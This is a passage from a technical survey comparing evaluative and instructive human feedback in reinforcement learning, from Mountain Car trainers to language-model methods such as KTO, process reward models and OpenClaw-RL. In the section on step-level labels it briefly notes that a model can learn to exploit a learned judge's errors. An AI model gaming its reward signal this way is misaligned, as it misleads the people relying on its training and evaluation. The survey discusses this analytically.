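The agent that received instructions earned more reward (p = 3 × 10⁻⁷), finished its episodes in fewer steps (p = 0.004) and took less time to train (p = 0.0008). The number of messages people gave did not differ significantly (p = 0.26). On scales from 0 to 10, people rated this agent as less frustrating, more intelligent, quicker to respond, better at the task and more transparent in how it used their input. All five differences were significant at the 0.05 level.

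This is better evidence than the smaller trials gave that people can teach an agent more effectively with instructions than with evaluations. But the algorithms also differed in ways that favoured instructions, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the kind of advice. A single instruction, such as "right", could control five moves and all later visits to the same states, and it always overrode the agent's own choice. An evaluation applied only to what the agent had done, and the Policy Shaping agent weighed it against its own experience.

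The two kinds of advice also used different language. People giving instructions used only the words "up", "down", "left" and "right". People giving evaluations could phrase them as they liked, as in "That is a bad idea", and sentiment-analysis software then classified each remark as positive or negative. Krening and Feigh used a classifier trained on film reviews. If it misclassified a remark, the agent would have received the opposite evaluation, a risk that instructions didn't carry.

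People's explanations of their frustration also suggest that the algorithm contributed to it. They mentioned feeling powerless, not understanding the agent's choices, complicated instructions and slow reactions. A designer could fix some of these problems without changing the kind of advice, for example by having the agent stop and try something else whenever it hears "no".

When the simulated teacher advised on 20% of steps, agents that followed each instruction for five steps learned faster at first but ended up with a worse policy than agents that followed it for one. The five-step agents stored instructions for states where the instructions made no sense, and kept walking into walls. Krening and Feigh expect a person to notice and correct this quickly, but the person would have to still be watching.

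### The same learner for both kinds of advice

Converting all advice into the same form can help separate the effect of the message from that of the algorithm. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Yannick Metz and co-workers trained a reward model from each of six types of feedback, then used each model to train an agent with the same reinforcement learning method. Two types were evaluative (ratings from 1 to 10 and comparisons) and two were informative (demonstrations and corrections). The other two were values assigned to groups of similar state-action pairs and judgments of which of two such groups was better.

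The researchers tested these types of feedback in ten simulated environments, including walking, moving an object with a robot arm and driving on a motorway. Programs generated all the feedback, with 10,000 items of each type in a dataset. Ratings were based on how much reward the agent had earned in a stretch of up to 50 steps. For a correction, an expert agent started from the same state as the original agent, and the researchers kept its attempt only if it earned more. The reward models all had the same architecture, but the formula for fitting them depended on the type of feedback. Models trained on ratings learned to predict the rating itself. Those trained on corrections or demonstrations learned from comparisons, in which the expert's behaviour was preferred to the original attempt for corrections and to random behaviour for demonstrations.

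Neither evaluations nor instructions were consistently better. Descriptions generally produced the best agents, but demonstrations did best in a swimming task. Some types of feedback produced agents as good as the experts in three environments, but in other environments agents did much worse than those trained on the true reward.

As the researchers added noise to the feedback, reward models trained on ratings and comparisons lost more of their agreement with the true reward than those trained on descriptions. Models trained on demonstrations started with lower agreement, but noise affected them less. Agreement with the true reward predicted the agent's performance poorly. In a simulated humanoid task, demonstrations produced near-expert agents even though the reward model agreed poorly with the true reward. Moderate noise sometimes improved the final agents, especially with corrections,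 perhaps because it kept the reward model from relying too much on tiny differences.

Instructions did not have the large lead here that they had in Kircher's first study and in the taxi task, and the setup helps explain why. The simulated evaluators judged behaviour from many stages of expert agents' training, so they saw good actions without having to wait for a beginner to find them by chance. The instructions affected the agent only through the reward model, so they couldn't steer it immediately.

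The comparison also matches the two kinds of advice by number of messages, not by the work of giving them. A person could rate 10,000 clips, though it would be tedious, but demonstrating 10,000 stretches of 50 steps would mean controlling a simulated body expertly for half a million steps.

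## Noisy, biased and inconsistent evaluations

About half of the evaluations in Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car trial were wrong. The harm from such errors depends less on their number than on whether they follow a pattern.

| Kind of error | Example in Mountain Car | Effect on the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Random slip | The trainer hits the wrong key | It learns more slowly |
| Lean towards praise | She lets many bad moves pass as good | It may settle for a bad move |
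| Drift | She gets tired, or her standards change | Early and late evaluations conflict |
| Different use of the scale | One trainer's 6 means the same as another's 9 | Pooled ratings mislead it |
| Mistake tied to certain states | She thinks backing up the left-hand hill is wrong | It learns the wrong action there |

*An Evaluation Methodology for Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Simulated Users* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2021) has a similar list that also includes delay and gaps in the adviser's knowledge. Ratings that shift with the agent's behaviour are also a form of drift, though the trainer may not be making a mistake.

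### Random slips

Suppose a correct label is worth $+r$ for a good action and $-r$ for a bad one, and each label is right with probability $C$, whatever the state or action. A good action then earns on average

$$C\,r + (1-C)(-r) = (2C-1)\,r$$

and a bad action earns the same amount with a minus sign. At $C = 0.8$, the average is 60% of the full reward, and at $C = 0.55$ it is 10%. As long as $C$ is above 0.5, good actions still come out positive and bad ones negative, so an agent with enough labels can learn the right policy.

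Li, Das and Taylor (2024), in *CANDERE-COACH*, saw this in cart pole, a pole-balancing task. Their scripted teacher gave the wrong label 40% of the time, so the average label was only a fifth of the full reward. With unlimited feedback, a Deep COACH agent still learned the task, but slowly. When labels were limited, the agent's performance fell sharply and it lost what it had learned.

The number of labels matters because noise shrinks the average label but not the individual ones. At $C = 0.55$, the average is a tenth of $r$, but each label still moves the agent by the full $r$. Increasing $r$ doesn't help, because it magnifies the errors equally. In Pac-Man experiments with simulated errors, *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that raising the human reward to 100 points badly hurt reward shaping and Q augmentation, even with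 few errors. It recommends keeping the human reward fairly low.

A designer can also collect several labels for the same state-action pair and take a majority vote. With three labels at $C = 0.8$, the majority is right with probability

$$C^3 + 3C^2(1-C) = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

Seven labels are enough to pass 95%. For a less reliable trainer, the usual normal approximation gives the number of labels needed for 95% as

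$$n \approx \frac{1.645^2\;C(1-C)}{(C-0.5)^2}$$

which is about 270 at $C = 0.55$. Mountain Car has 1,200 state-action pairs, so at half a second per keypress, labelling them all that often would take 45 hours.

Voting also requires the errors to be independent. It can correct a slip of the finger, but not a misunderstanding that the trainer repeats.

### Mistakes tied to certain states

Suppose a trainer is right 90% of the time in most states but only 20% of the time on the left-hand slope of the valley, and a seventh of her evaluations concern that slope. Her overall accuracy is 80%, but on the slope, accelerating left while rolling left receives an average reward of $(2 \times 0.2 - 1)\,r = -0.6\,r$, and accelerating right receives $+0.6\,r$. More evaluations only strengthen the agent's preference for the wrong action. Since the car needs that slope to gain speed, it may never get out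 of the valley.

Uneven accuracy in a trainer's feedback can mislead the agent even if accuracy never drops below 0.5. For example, a trainer might recognise correct steps 90% of the time on one route to a goal and 60% of the time on another, although every step on both routes is correct. With reward shaping at $\beta = 1$ and an environment reward of −1 per step, the average total reward per step is −0.2 on the first route and −0.8 on the second. Without discounting, the agent would prefer the first route even if it were almost four times as long.

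Such errors can come from ordinary gaps in a teacher's knowledge. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz, 2020) gives the example of a teacher who doesn't know how far a robot arm's joints can bend. She may recommend an efficient path that the arm cannot safely follow, while judging its other movements correctly.

### The lean towards praise

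Errors can also depend on whether the action was good. Let $a$ be the probability that the trainer calls a good action bad, and $b$ the probability that she calls a bad action good. The averages are then

$$\text{good action: } (1-2a)\,r \qquad \text{bad action: } (2b-1)\,r$$

A generous trainer with $a = 0.05$ and $b = 0.6$ gives good actions $0.9\,r$ and bad ones $0.2\,r$ on average. Good actions still rank higher, but bad ones also have a positive average. A TAMER agent that happens to try a bad action first may stay with it, because it predicts a higher evaluation for that action than the zero it predicts for untried ones. If the agent adds up its rewards, the same generosity can let it gain reward by driving in loops.

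Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) found that untrained people leaned towards praise when teaching a simulated robot a new task. In Bignold and colleagues' trial, 66.22% of evaluations were positive on average, ranging from 57.14% to 100% across the ten evaluators. If each person had been equally likely to lean either way, the chance of all ten leaning towards praise would have been about one in a thousand.

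Bignold and colleagues treat any departure from 50% positive evaluations as bias, but 50% is the right baseline only if half of the car's actions were correct. A car that acts at random is right a third of the time, so a person who evaluated every step accurately would give praise 33% of the time. A person who praises good moves and stays silent after bad ones makes no mistakes, yet all of her evaluations are positive. An agent can allow for this by learning what her silence means, but it has a harder problem if she praises bad moves. The share of positive evaluations doesn't distinguish silence after bad moves from praise for them.

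### Tiredness and mental effort

Bignold and colleagues also describe a study by Cakmak and Thomaz in which people became bored and frustrated when a learner kept asking them questions. Some said they had begun to "turn their brain off" or had lost track of what they were teaching. People reacted similarly when they repeatedly had to tell a film recommender whether it was right.

Some kinds of feedback take more effort than others. In *Interaction Considerations in Learning from Humans*, Koppol, Admoni and Simmons (2021) had 144 people try four ways of teaching. Half the participants worked with a simulated lunar lander and half with image captions. The four ways were giving a thumbs up or down, choosing the better of two options, demonstrating the answer, and marking the best part of a flight or the part of an image that best justified its caption. While teaching, participants also had to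 press a key whenever a circle turned pink, because slow reactions are a sign of mental load.

People rated marking the best part as the most effort in both tasks, and were less confident in those answers than in a thumbs up or down. People do not always prefer the least demanding kind of feedback. With the lander, they reacted more slowly to the circle while demonstrating than while giving a thumbs up or down, yet they ranked demonstrating as their favourite method. For captions, they preferred thumbs.

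The two measures of effort did not always agree. With captions, people reacted fastest to the circle during the method they rated hardest, possibly because they spent longer on each question and had more time to look at it. The study did not measure whether people's answers were right, and five questions per method are too few to show how people get tired.

Keeping trainers interested can get them to give more feedback without improving its quality. In *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, Li, Hung and colleagues tested two displays with 51 trainers, one showing the agent's uncertainty and the other its performance. Both led people to train longer and give more feedback, but only the performance display improved the agents.

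### Thumbs up or ten out of ten?

A rating out of ten can express more than a thumbs up, but it also gives the trainer more ways to be inconsistent. *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”* (Yu, Aronson and colleagues, 2023) measured this inconsistency in 90 online workers, who watched three-second clips of a robot arm trying to press a button. Half labelled each clip good or bad, and the other half rated it from 0 to 10. The researchers did not tell the workers that the second hundred clips were identical to the first hundred.

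| Feedback | Counted as the same answer | Clips given the same answer both times | If answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good or bad | Exact match | 76.3% | 50% |
| 0 to 10 | Exact match | 25.2% | 9% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 1 point | 58.2% | 26% |
| 0 to 10 | Within 2 points | 77.7% | 40% |

The last column assumes that people pick every answer equally often, and chance agreement is higher if they favour part of the scale. The column still shows why the exact-match comparison is unfair to ratings, because repeating a 7 exactly is a much stricter requirement than repeating "good". With a tolerance of two points, the two groups did not differ significantly.

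The figure for good or bad labels also gives a rough idea of how often people mislabel clips. If a person has a settled opinion of each clip and expresses it correctly with probability $q$, she gives the same label twice with probability $q^2 + (1-q)^2$. This equals 76.3% when $q$ is about 0.86. But $q$ measures only how well her labels match her own opinion, and someone who misunderstood the task could still agree with herself every time.

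People's standards also changed, even though the robot did exactly the same thing both times. For 74 of the 90 people, the average rating changed by more than half a point or the share of "good" labels changed by more than five percentage points. Some of these changes are probably chance, because random slips at the rate just estimated would move the share of "good" labels that far in more than a quarter of cases. By a stricter test, the change was significant for 15 of the 45 people who gave labels and 27 of the 45 who gave ratings. Most of those who changed became more generous.

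*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* describes a 2011 method that used a trainer's evaluations of +0.5 and −0.5 as rewards. The method learned useful policies when the trainer was consistent, and worse ones when her feedback changed over time.

Differences between people were larger still. On average, each person who gave ratings differed significantly from 84% of the others in their group, compared with 58% for people who gave labels. Ratings took hardly any longer to give than labels, and each group took about 30 minutes in total. Yu and colleagues also compared the feedback with action values, action rankings and advantages, and found no significant difference in how well labels and ratings matched them.

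### Putting ratings on a common scale

Suppose a strict trainer gives bad moves a 2 and good moves a 6, while a lenient one gives them a 6 and a 10. An agent that pools their ratings will treat the strict trainer's good moves as equal to the lenient trainer's bad ones. Subtracting each trainer's average rating turns both pairs into −2 and +2.

But an average only works as a dividing line while the agent makes both good and bad moves. Once it makes mostly good ones, the average rises, and the agent starts counting merely decent moves as failures. Yu and colleagues' method, STEADY, instead sorts each person's ratings into a positive and a negative group:

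1. It splits the first 20 ratings at their average.
2. It tries each new rating in both groups and puts it where it makes the two groups more distinct.
3. It gives the rating more weight if it lies on the far side of its group from the other group, and less if it lies between the two.
4. If a rating could plausibly belong to either group, the method moves the lowest positive rating and the highest negative rating across, to reduce the overlap.

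The agent then learns from the sign and weight instead of the original number. Yu and colleagues trained one TAMER agent on each person's recorded feedback and ran it ten times on the robot, where total rewards could range from −50 to 14. Agents that used STEADY scored 4.22 points higher on average than those trained on good or bad labels. They scored 5.12 points higher than agents trained on the raw ratings minus 5, and 6.07 points higher than agents that compared each rating with the average of the last 20.

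Without STEADY, ratings worked slightly worse than labels, and their extra information was useful only after rescaling. However, the labels and ratings came from different people. Everyone also judged recordings, so the experiment doesn't show how well STEADY works when a trainer reacts to a learning agent. The best number of rating options is also unclear. *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning*, whose method learns from ratings in several classes, reports that too few or too many classes can be a disadvantage.

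Ji and Chen also turn ratings into comparisons, but only compare ratings given within a few seconds of each other, which removes slow drift but can leave random errors. Suppose the noise in each score is normally distributed with a variance of 0.8. The noise then reverses the order of two runs about 35% of the time if their true scores are half a point apart, but only about 1% of the time if they are three points apart. An agent that treats every comparison as certain will therefore learn many false preferences from close scores.

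*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) tested ways to soften these comparisons, using simulated scores for whole runs with noise of that variance. One version made every comparison less certain by a small fixed amount, and another adapted the amount. The adaptive version did best when a robot had to press a button, but in an easier running task it did no better than treating comparisons as certain. Choosing the pairs of runs the learner was most uncertain about works well with a perfect teacher, but it worked poorly with noisy scores.

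### Finding out whom to trust

When several people evaluate the same actions, a simple majority can do worse than the best adviser alone. Suppose one adviser is right 90% of the time and two others 60%. Their majority is right 79% of the time, because the two weaker advisers sometimes outvote the best one. The best rule weights each vote by $\ln\frac{C}{1-C}$, where $C$ is the probability that the adviser is right. Advise gives a single label the same weight. The weights are 2.20 for the best adviser and 0.41 for each of the others, so the best adviser always outweighs the other two combined, and the group is right 90% of the time.

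The designer can estimate these reliabilities without knowing any right answers, from how often the advisers agree. If two advisers make independent errors and agree with probability $g_{12}$, then

$$2g_{12} - 1 = (2C_1 - 1)(2C_2 - 1)$$

Three advisers give three such equations, and solving them for the first adviser gives

$$(2C_1 - 1)^2 = \frac{(2g_{12}-1)(2g_{13}-1)}{2g_{23}-1}$$

In the example, the best adviser agrees with each of the others 58% of the time, and the others agree with each other 52% of the time. The formula gives $0.16 \times 0.16 / 0.04 = 0.64$, so $2C_1 - 1 = 0.8$ and $C_1 = 0.9$.

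This takes a lot of data, because 52% agreement is hard to distinguish from 50%. Measuring the agreement rate to within about half a percentage point takes around 10,000 evaluations of the same actions by both advisers. The method also fails if the advisers share a misconception, because they will agree and look reliable. Erskine and colleagues' extension of Advise estimates advisers' reliability during training.

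### Finding the wrong labels

A single reliability for each person can't correct mistakes tied to certain states. Kessler Faulkner and colleagues designed REPaIR for this problem. It checks evaluations against the environment reward:

1. The agent records every state-action pair in an episode with the evaluation it received, and the total reward at the end.
2. For each combination of state, action and evaluation, it keeps the highest total from any episode that contained it.
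3. It rescales this total so that the worst recorded value is 0 and the best is 1. The result is its trust in a positive evaluation. For a negative one, the trust is 1 minus the result.
4. It keeps evaluations with high trust, reverses those with very low trust and discards the rest.

Suppose the totals recorded in Mountain Car range from −200 to −100. The trainer has said "no" to accelerating left on the left-hand slope, but an episode with that move scored −105. The rescaled total is 0.95, so the trust in her "no" is 0.05. If the lower threshold is 0.05, the agent changes the "no" to a "yes".

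Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tested this in a simulated task in which the agent had to put four objects in one bin and two in another. The simulated teacher was always right in some states and always wrong in the others. They compared REPaIR, with the trust setting of the underlying method fixed at 0.8, with the same method without REPaIR at ten different trust settings. The table gives the number of settings that REPaIR significantly beat, followed by the number that significantly beat it:

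| States with correct feedback | Action biasing | Control sharing | Advise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7 / 2 | 7 / 2 | 5 / 4 |
| 40% | 10 / 0 | 8 / 0 | 10 / 0 |
| 80% | 3 / 3 | 0 / 4 | 5 / 2 |
| 100% | 1 / 6 | 3 / 5 | 6 / 3 |

REPaIR helped most when the teacher was right in 40% of states, where no single level of trust suits the whole task. Even then, it mainly prevented the feedback from doing harm, and did not beat an agent that received no feedback. With a perfect teacher, action biasing did better without REPaIR at six of the ten trust settings, and control sharing did better without it at five, because an agent gets the most out of such a teacher's evaluations by trusting them fully.

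REPaIR credits every action in a successful episode, including the bad ones, so one lucky episode can lead it to treat praise for a mistake as reliable. It also depends on the environment reward being correct. In a trial with a real robot arm, the evaluations came from a camera system that could not detect the cup whenever the arm blocked its view. Results were better on average with REPaIR than with Advise alone, but with only five runs per method the difference was not significant (p = 0.44).

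Li, Das and Taylor's method, CANDERE-COACH, needs no environment reward but does need some labels that are known to be correct. To the best of their knowledge, no earlier method had explicitly detected and corrected errors in evaluative feedback, but REPaIR had done so in 2020. Their method works like this:

1. A small network, the classifier, learns from a few dozen correct labels to predict whether the teacher would approve of an action.
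2. As the agent learns, it stores the teacher's new labels and regularly draws a batch of them.
3. The classifier ranks the labels in the batch by how surprising they are. If the designer knows that 30% of labels are wrong, it keeps the least surprising 70%.
4. It reverses some of the most surprising labels, on the grounds that a wrong "good" must mean "bad".
5. The agent learns from the cleaned batch with Deep COACH, and the classifier trains on it too.

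When labels were limited and 30% of them were wrong, CANDERE-COACH learned cart pole well, while Deep COACH was unstable. CANDERE-COACH was also the only method to pass the success score of 200 in Lunar Lander. With 40% wrong, it still did best but fell short of 200. The researchers gave Deep COACH the same number of correct labels to start with, so those labels alone do not explain CANDERE-COACH's advantage.

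Retraining the classifier was essential. In one cart pole test with 25 correct starting labels and 30% noise, about 95% of the labels the retrained classifier kept were correct. Without retraining, only around 70% were correct, no better than keeping every label, because the agent had moved on to states the classifier had not learned about. When the starting labels also contained errors, the method still worked with 10% or 20% noise but began to fail at 30%.

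All of these tests used a scripted teacher that made random errors at a known rate. A person with a consistent misconception would be harder to handle, because the classifier could learn the pattern in her wrong labels and might then remove the correct labels that conflict with them. Li, Das and Taylor leave systematic errors and tests with people to future work.

### Wrong instructions

A wrong instruction does less lasting harm than a wrong evaluation if the agent follows it only once. Suppose the car learns by Q-learning and a trainer mistakenly tells it to accelerate right. The car wastes a step, but it receives the real reward and records what the action led to. A mistaken "yes" after the same move would add 1 to the reward and leave the table entry 0.25 too high.

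Mistaken instructions can also be easier to outvote than mistaken evaluations. Suppose advisers name the right one of eight actions 55% of the time, and their mistakes are spread evenly over the other seven. Each wrong action gets about 6% of the votes, so with about ten instructions the most popular action is right 95% of the time. If advisers instead give yes/no labels that are each right 55% of the time, it takes about 270 labels for the majority to be that reliable. Instructions lose this advantage if there are only two actions, as for the advisers in Mountain Car, or if everyone makes the same mistake.

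The danger grows when the agent stores advice and reuses it. Bignold, Cruz and colleagues (2021), in *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, point out that an agent that always follows a stored instruction never tries the alternative, so it cannot discover that the instruction was wrong. Recognising all the wrong advice would require already knowing the solution, so they apply a technique called probabilistic policy reuse to all advice. In a state with stored advice, the agent follows it with a probability that falls over time, and otherwise takes the action it currently estimates to be best or explores at random.

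*A Broad-persistent Advising Approach for Deep Interactive Reinforcement Learning in Robotic Environments* (2021) starts the probability of following advice at 80% and also applies each instruction to similar states. This extends good advice to more states, but it spreads mistakes too. For example, one wrong instruction might cover five states that the car has to cross in a row, where its own choices would be right. At 80%, the car ignores the advice in all five about once in 3,000 attempts. When the probability has fallen to 10%, it does so 59% of the time. A follow-up paper, *Broad-persistent Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning Scenarios* (2022), finds that learning depends heavily on how accurately the agent judges which states are similar.

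A trainer can also correct stored advice instead of waiting for it to fade. In *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning*, she gives advice as rules. If she disagrees with a rule's recommended action, the system shows her the situation she wrote the rule for and how the current one differs. Suppose she has told the car to accelerate left everywhere on the left-hand slope, and it is now rolling right. The system shows her that its direction has changed, so she adds an exception for that case, and the original rule still applies when the car is rolling left.

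The same fading works for stored evaluations, but advice can fade safely only if the agent has something else to learn from. A TAMER agent has no environment reward, so its trainer has to notice her own mistakes and correct them.

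## Evaluative and directive feedback for language models

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's reply is evaluative advice, as is a "no" to the car in Mountain Car. "No, put it in a table" is informative advice, which recent work on language models calls directive feedback. The two problems differ mainly in size. The car has three actions and 400 states. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 100,000 possible actions at each step. The model also almost never encounters the same state twice, so a judgement of one reply is useful only if the model can generalise from it.

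### What a thumbs-down refers to

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, give a small example. A user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO as the answer. The model replies "YES, water is wet." If she presses thumbs-down, the meaning of her feedback depends on what the designer counts as one action:

| One action is | The state is | What the thumbs-down could refer to |
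|---|---|---|
| A token | The question and the reply so far | The comma after "YES", where the reply should have ended |
| A step | The question and the earlier steps | The unwanted explanation, "water is wet" |
| The whole reply | The conversation so far | Everything, including the correct "YES" |

The user knows she objects to the extra words, but the system receives only one bad rating for the whole reply. The designer again has a credit assignment problem, this time working out which parts of the reply led to the rating.

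The simplest choice is to treat the whole reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ as one action. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so

$$\log \pi(y \mid x) = \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})$$

where $y_{<i}$ is the part of the reply before token $i$. In a basic policy-gradient update, a reward of −1 for the reply is therefore the same as a reward of −1 for each of its tokens. "YES" gets as much blame as the comma, and the model might respond by saying "NO" more often. Only many other labels, including praise for correct one-word answers, can separate the two.

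### Learning from single labels

In standard RLHF, people compare two replies, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their rewards. Adding ten points to the reward of every reply to a prompt would not change the formula's predictions, so a comparison doesn't show whether either reply was any good. A thumbs-up or thumbs-down does show this, but the rating depends on the person's standards, and people may reward flattery as well as accuracy. These ratings are also easier to collect, because nobody has to generate and read a second reply.

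Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, developed a method that learns from such labels without a separate reward model. KTO stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the two psychologists whose prospect theory describes how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. The method starts from a copy of the model as it was before this training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and measures how much more likely the current model is to write the reply:

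$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

It then compares $r$ with a reference point $z_0$, the average of $r$ over the replies that the current model would write itself. The value of a labelled reply is

$$v = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r - z_0)\big) & \text{if the label is "good"} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0 - r)\big) & \text{if the label is "bad"} \end{cases}$$

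and training tries to raise it. Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, $\beta$ sets how quickly the value levels off, and the two weights $\lambda$ balance the good and bad labels. If bad labels outnumber good ones by ten to one, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend giving each good one 10 to 15 times the weight. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) describes the method as a variant of logistic regression, the standard way to fit a yes/no classifier.

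The difference $r - z_0$ has the same form as an advantage. Changing all replies indiscriminately raises $z_0$ too, so the model can't easily gain that way and has to learn what distinguishes the good replies.

The logistic function also limits the effect of labels that strongly conflict with what the model has learned. Suppose someone labelled a reply "good", but other training has made it so unlikely that $r - z_0 = -50$. With the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the label pushes on $r$ with only about 3% of the maximum force. By contrast, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on comparisons, pushes with over 99% of its maximum force when the preferred reply's $r$ is 50 below the other's. KTO's behaviour helps when the label is a mistake, but hurts when the label is right and the model has something difficult to learn.

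Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO on the same data by splitting each comparison into a "good" label for the winner and a "bad" label for the loser. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the model solved 39.0% before training with either method, 40.0% after DPO and 53.5% after KTO. When KTO used only one reply from each pair, which halved the data, the model still solved 50.0%. On tests of general knowledge and programming, the two methods scored within a point of each other. In another test on Llama-7B, KTO still beat DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good replies.

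These results show that a learner can learn without pairs, but not how well it learns from real thumbs-up ratings. The labels came from comparisons, so "good" meant only that a reply was preferred to another one. Real users choose which replies to rate, and their standards differ. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) has since applied KTO to models that generate text by gradually refining it instead of writing one token at a time.

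### Labels on individual steps

When a model solves a problem in several steps, a person can label each step instead of the final result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) describes the best-known experiment of this kind. The researchers had people label the steps of maths solutions written by a version of GPT-4, and released the labels as PRM800K, a dataset of about 800,000 labels for 75,000 solutions.

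Labellers marked a step as neutral if it was correct, reasonable and easy to check, and as positive if it also made progress. They marked any other step as negative and stopped at the first negative one. The labels therefore add information to a verdict on the whole solution only if the solution is wrong, in which case they show where it first went wrong.

Lightman and colleagues used the labels to train a process reward model, a network that predicts whether each step is right. To score a whole solution, they multiplied the probabilities for its steps. A solution of five steps, each with a probability of 95%, scores 0.77, while one of ten such steps scores 0.60. When they took the highest-scoring of many attempts at each problem, it was right for 78.2% of 500 problems. On recent exam questions, this method reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model, which is trained only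 on whether final answers are right. Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose between finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them.

Early in Lightman and colleagues' project, labellers could also give informative advice by writing their own next step when every proposed one was bad. The solutions then often went through reasonable steps that made little progress, or needed constant human correction. The researchers dropped this option and collected about 95% of the labels without it.

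Few developers can afford hundreds of thousands of expert labels. The first common substitute was Monte Carlo estimation. As *MM-PRM* (2025) describes it, a program has the model finish the solution many times from a given step, then labels the step with the fraction of attempts that reach the right answer. If a right answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this fraction estimates the step's action value. Human labellers instead judge whether the step is correct. A wrong step can have a high value if the model usually notices the mistake later, and a correct step can have a low value if the rest of the problem is hard.

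Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, compared models trained on different kinds of labels. The test was ProcessBench, in which a model has to find the first wrong step in a maths solution or recognise that there is none:

| Model that checks the steps | Source of its training labels | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Monte Carlo estimation | 28.9 |
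| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | People (PRM800K) | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Monte Carlo estimation and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| GPT-5.4, only given instructions | None for this task | 79.4 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, only given instructions | None for this task | 60.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, trained by Fan and colleagues | Whether final answers were right | 85.2 |
| o1-mini, only given instructions | None for this task | 87.9 |

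The first two rows suggest that human labels are better than Monte Carlo ones for the same 7-billion-parameter model. The other rows show that developers no longer need human step labels to get a good checker for maths. They don't show that human labels are worse than automatic ones, because the models differ too. Even before any training for this task, Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored higher than the model trained on PRM800K.

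In Fan and colleagues' method, the model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step and then predicts whether the final answer is right. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is correct, regardless of its step labels. Training then makes the whole rewarded response more likely, including the step labels. This works because checking the steps is a good way to predict whether the answer is right. In one example, a solution claims that zero raised to a huge positive power is 1, and a model that spots this error can predict that the final answer is wrong. About 3,200 solutions, labelled only as right or wrong, were enough for training.

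Labels can also come from a model's internal routing. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong MoE Is All You Need for Process Supervision*, used mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. They gave a step a higher score if the model concentrated its routing on the chosen experts, and a lower one if this concentration varied a lot within the step. A reward model trained on these scores did best or tied for best in all 30 combinations of model and task, though it beat the strongest competing method by only about 1.5 points on average. Nobody judges the steps, and the score measures something like the model's confidence, so a confident mistake would get a good label.

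People still check automatic labels, and how often they agree with the labels depends on the task. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026), which trains a model to write software tests, reports that human checkers corrected 46 of 450 step labels. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which trains a model to answer questions by searching for documents, people agreed with 84% of a model's labels. When a second, frontier model checked the labels, agreement beyond chance was high for steps that gave an answer (0.82, where 1 is perfect) but close to zero for reasoning steps (0.12). The instructions asked whether a reasoning step added useful information, which careful judges can easily disagree about.

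Agents that act in the world have the same difficulty. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that, unlike in maths, it is often unclear whether a single action is correct. After Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking, its accuracy at finding an agent's first bad step rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%. An agent can take a poor step and still succeed, so the outcome is weaker evidence of whether each step was correct.

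An alternative to rewarding each step is to reward only the final answer. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a trustworthy automatic check of the answer is hard to exploit, whereas a learned judge of steps may be biased or badly calibrated, and a model can learn to exploit the judge's errors. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* therefore checks each step with ordinary program code, and *GRAIL* (2026) uses the model's own gradients to determine which tokens should get more credit for a correct answer.

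### OpenClaw-RL: a verdict and a hint from one message

No program can check whether a user liked the tone of an email. But her next message often reveals it, and may also explain what was wrong. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenClaw-RL*, first released in March 2026, built a system that learns from both. It trains the model behind OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, while people are using it. The state is the conversation so far, and the action is a whole reply or a call to a tool such as a file reader. The system learns from whatever comes next, which is either the user's message or the tool's output:

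1. A second language model, the judge, reads the assistant's reply and the user's next message. It votes +1 if the task seems to have gone well, −1 if the user wants something redone or changed, and 0 if it can't tell. The system can ask for several votes and take the majority.
2. The judge also decides whether the message contains a useful correction. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences. The system collects up to three hints for each reply.
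3. The system adds each hint to the original prompt and calculates how likely each token would have been if the model had known the hint beforehand.
4. It keeps the hint that leaves the model's most likely tokens most similar to what they were without it.
5. Training uses the vote as a reward for the whole reply and the changed probabilities as guidance for each token.

The reply about water shows how the last step works. After the user's complaint, the judge might write the hint "Answer with one word and no explanation." The hint hardly changes the probability of "YES", so that token gets almost no correction. The probabilities for the next token change a lot. For each of the four tokens $v$ that the model considered most likely at that point, the system calculates

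$$A_v = w_v \cdot \text{clip}\big(\log \pi_{\text{hint}}(v) - \log \pi(v),\ -1,\ 1\big)$$

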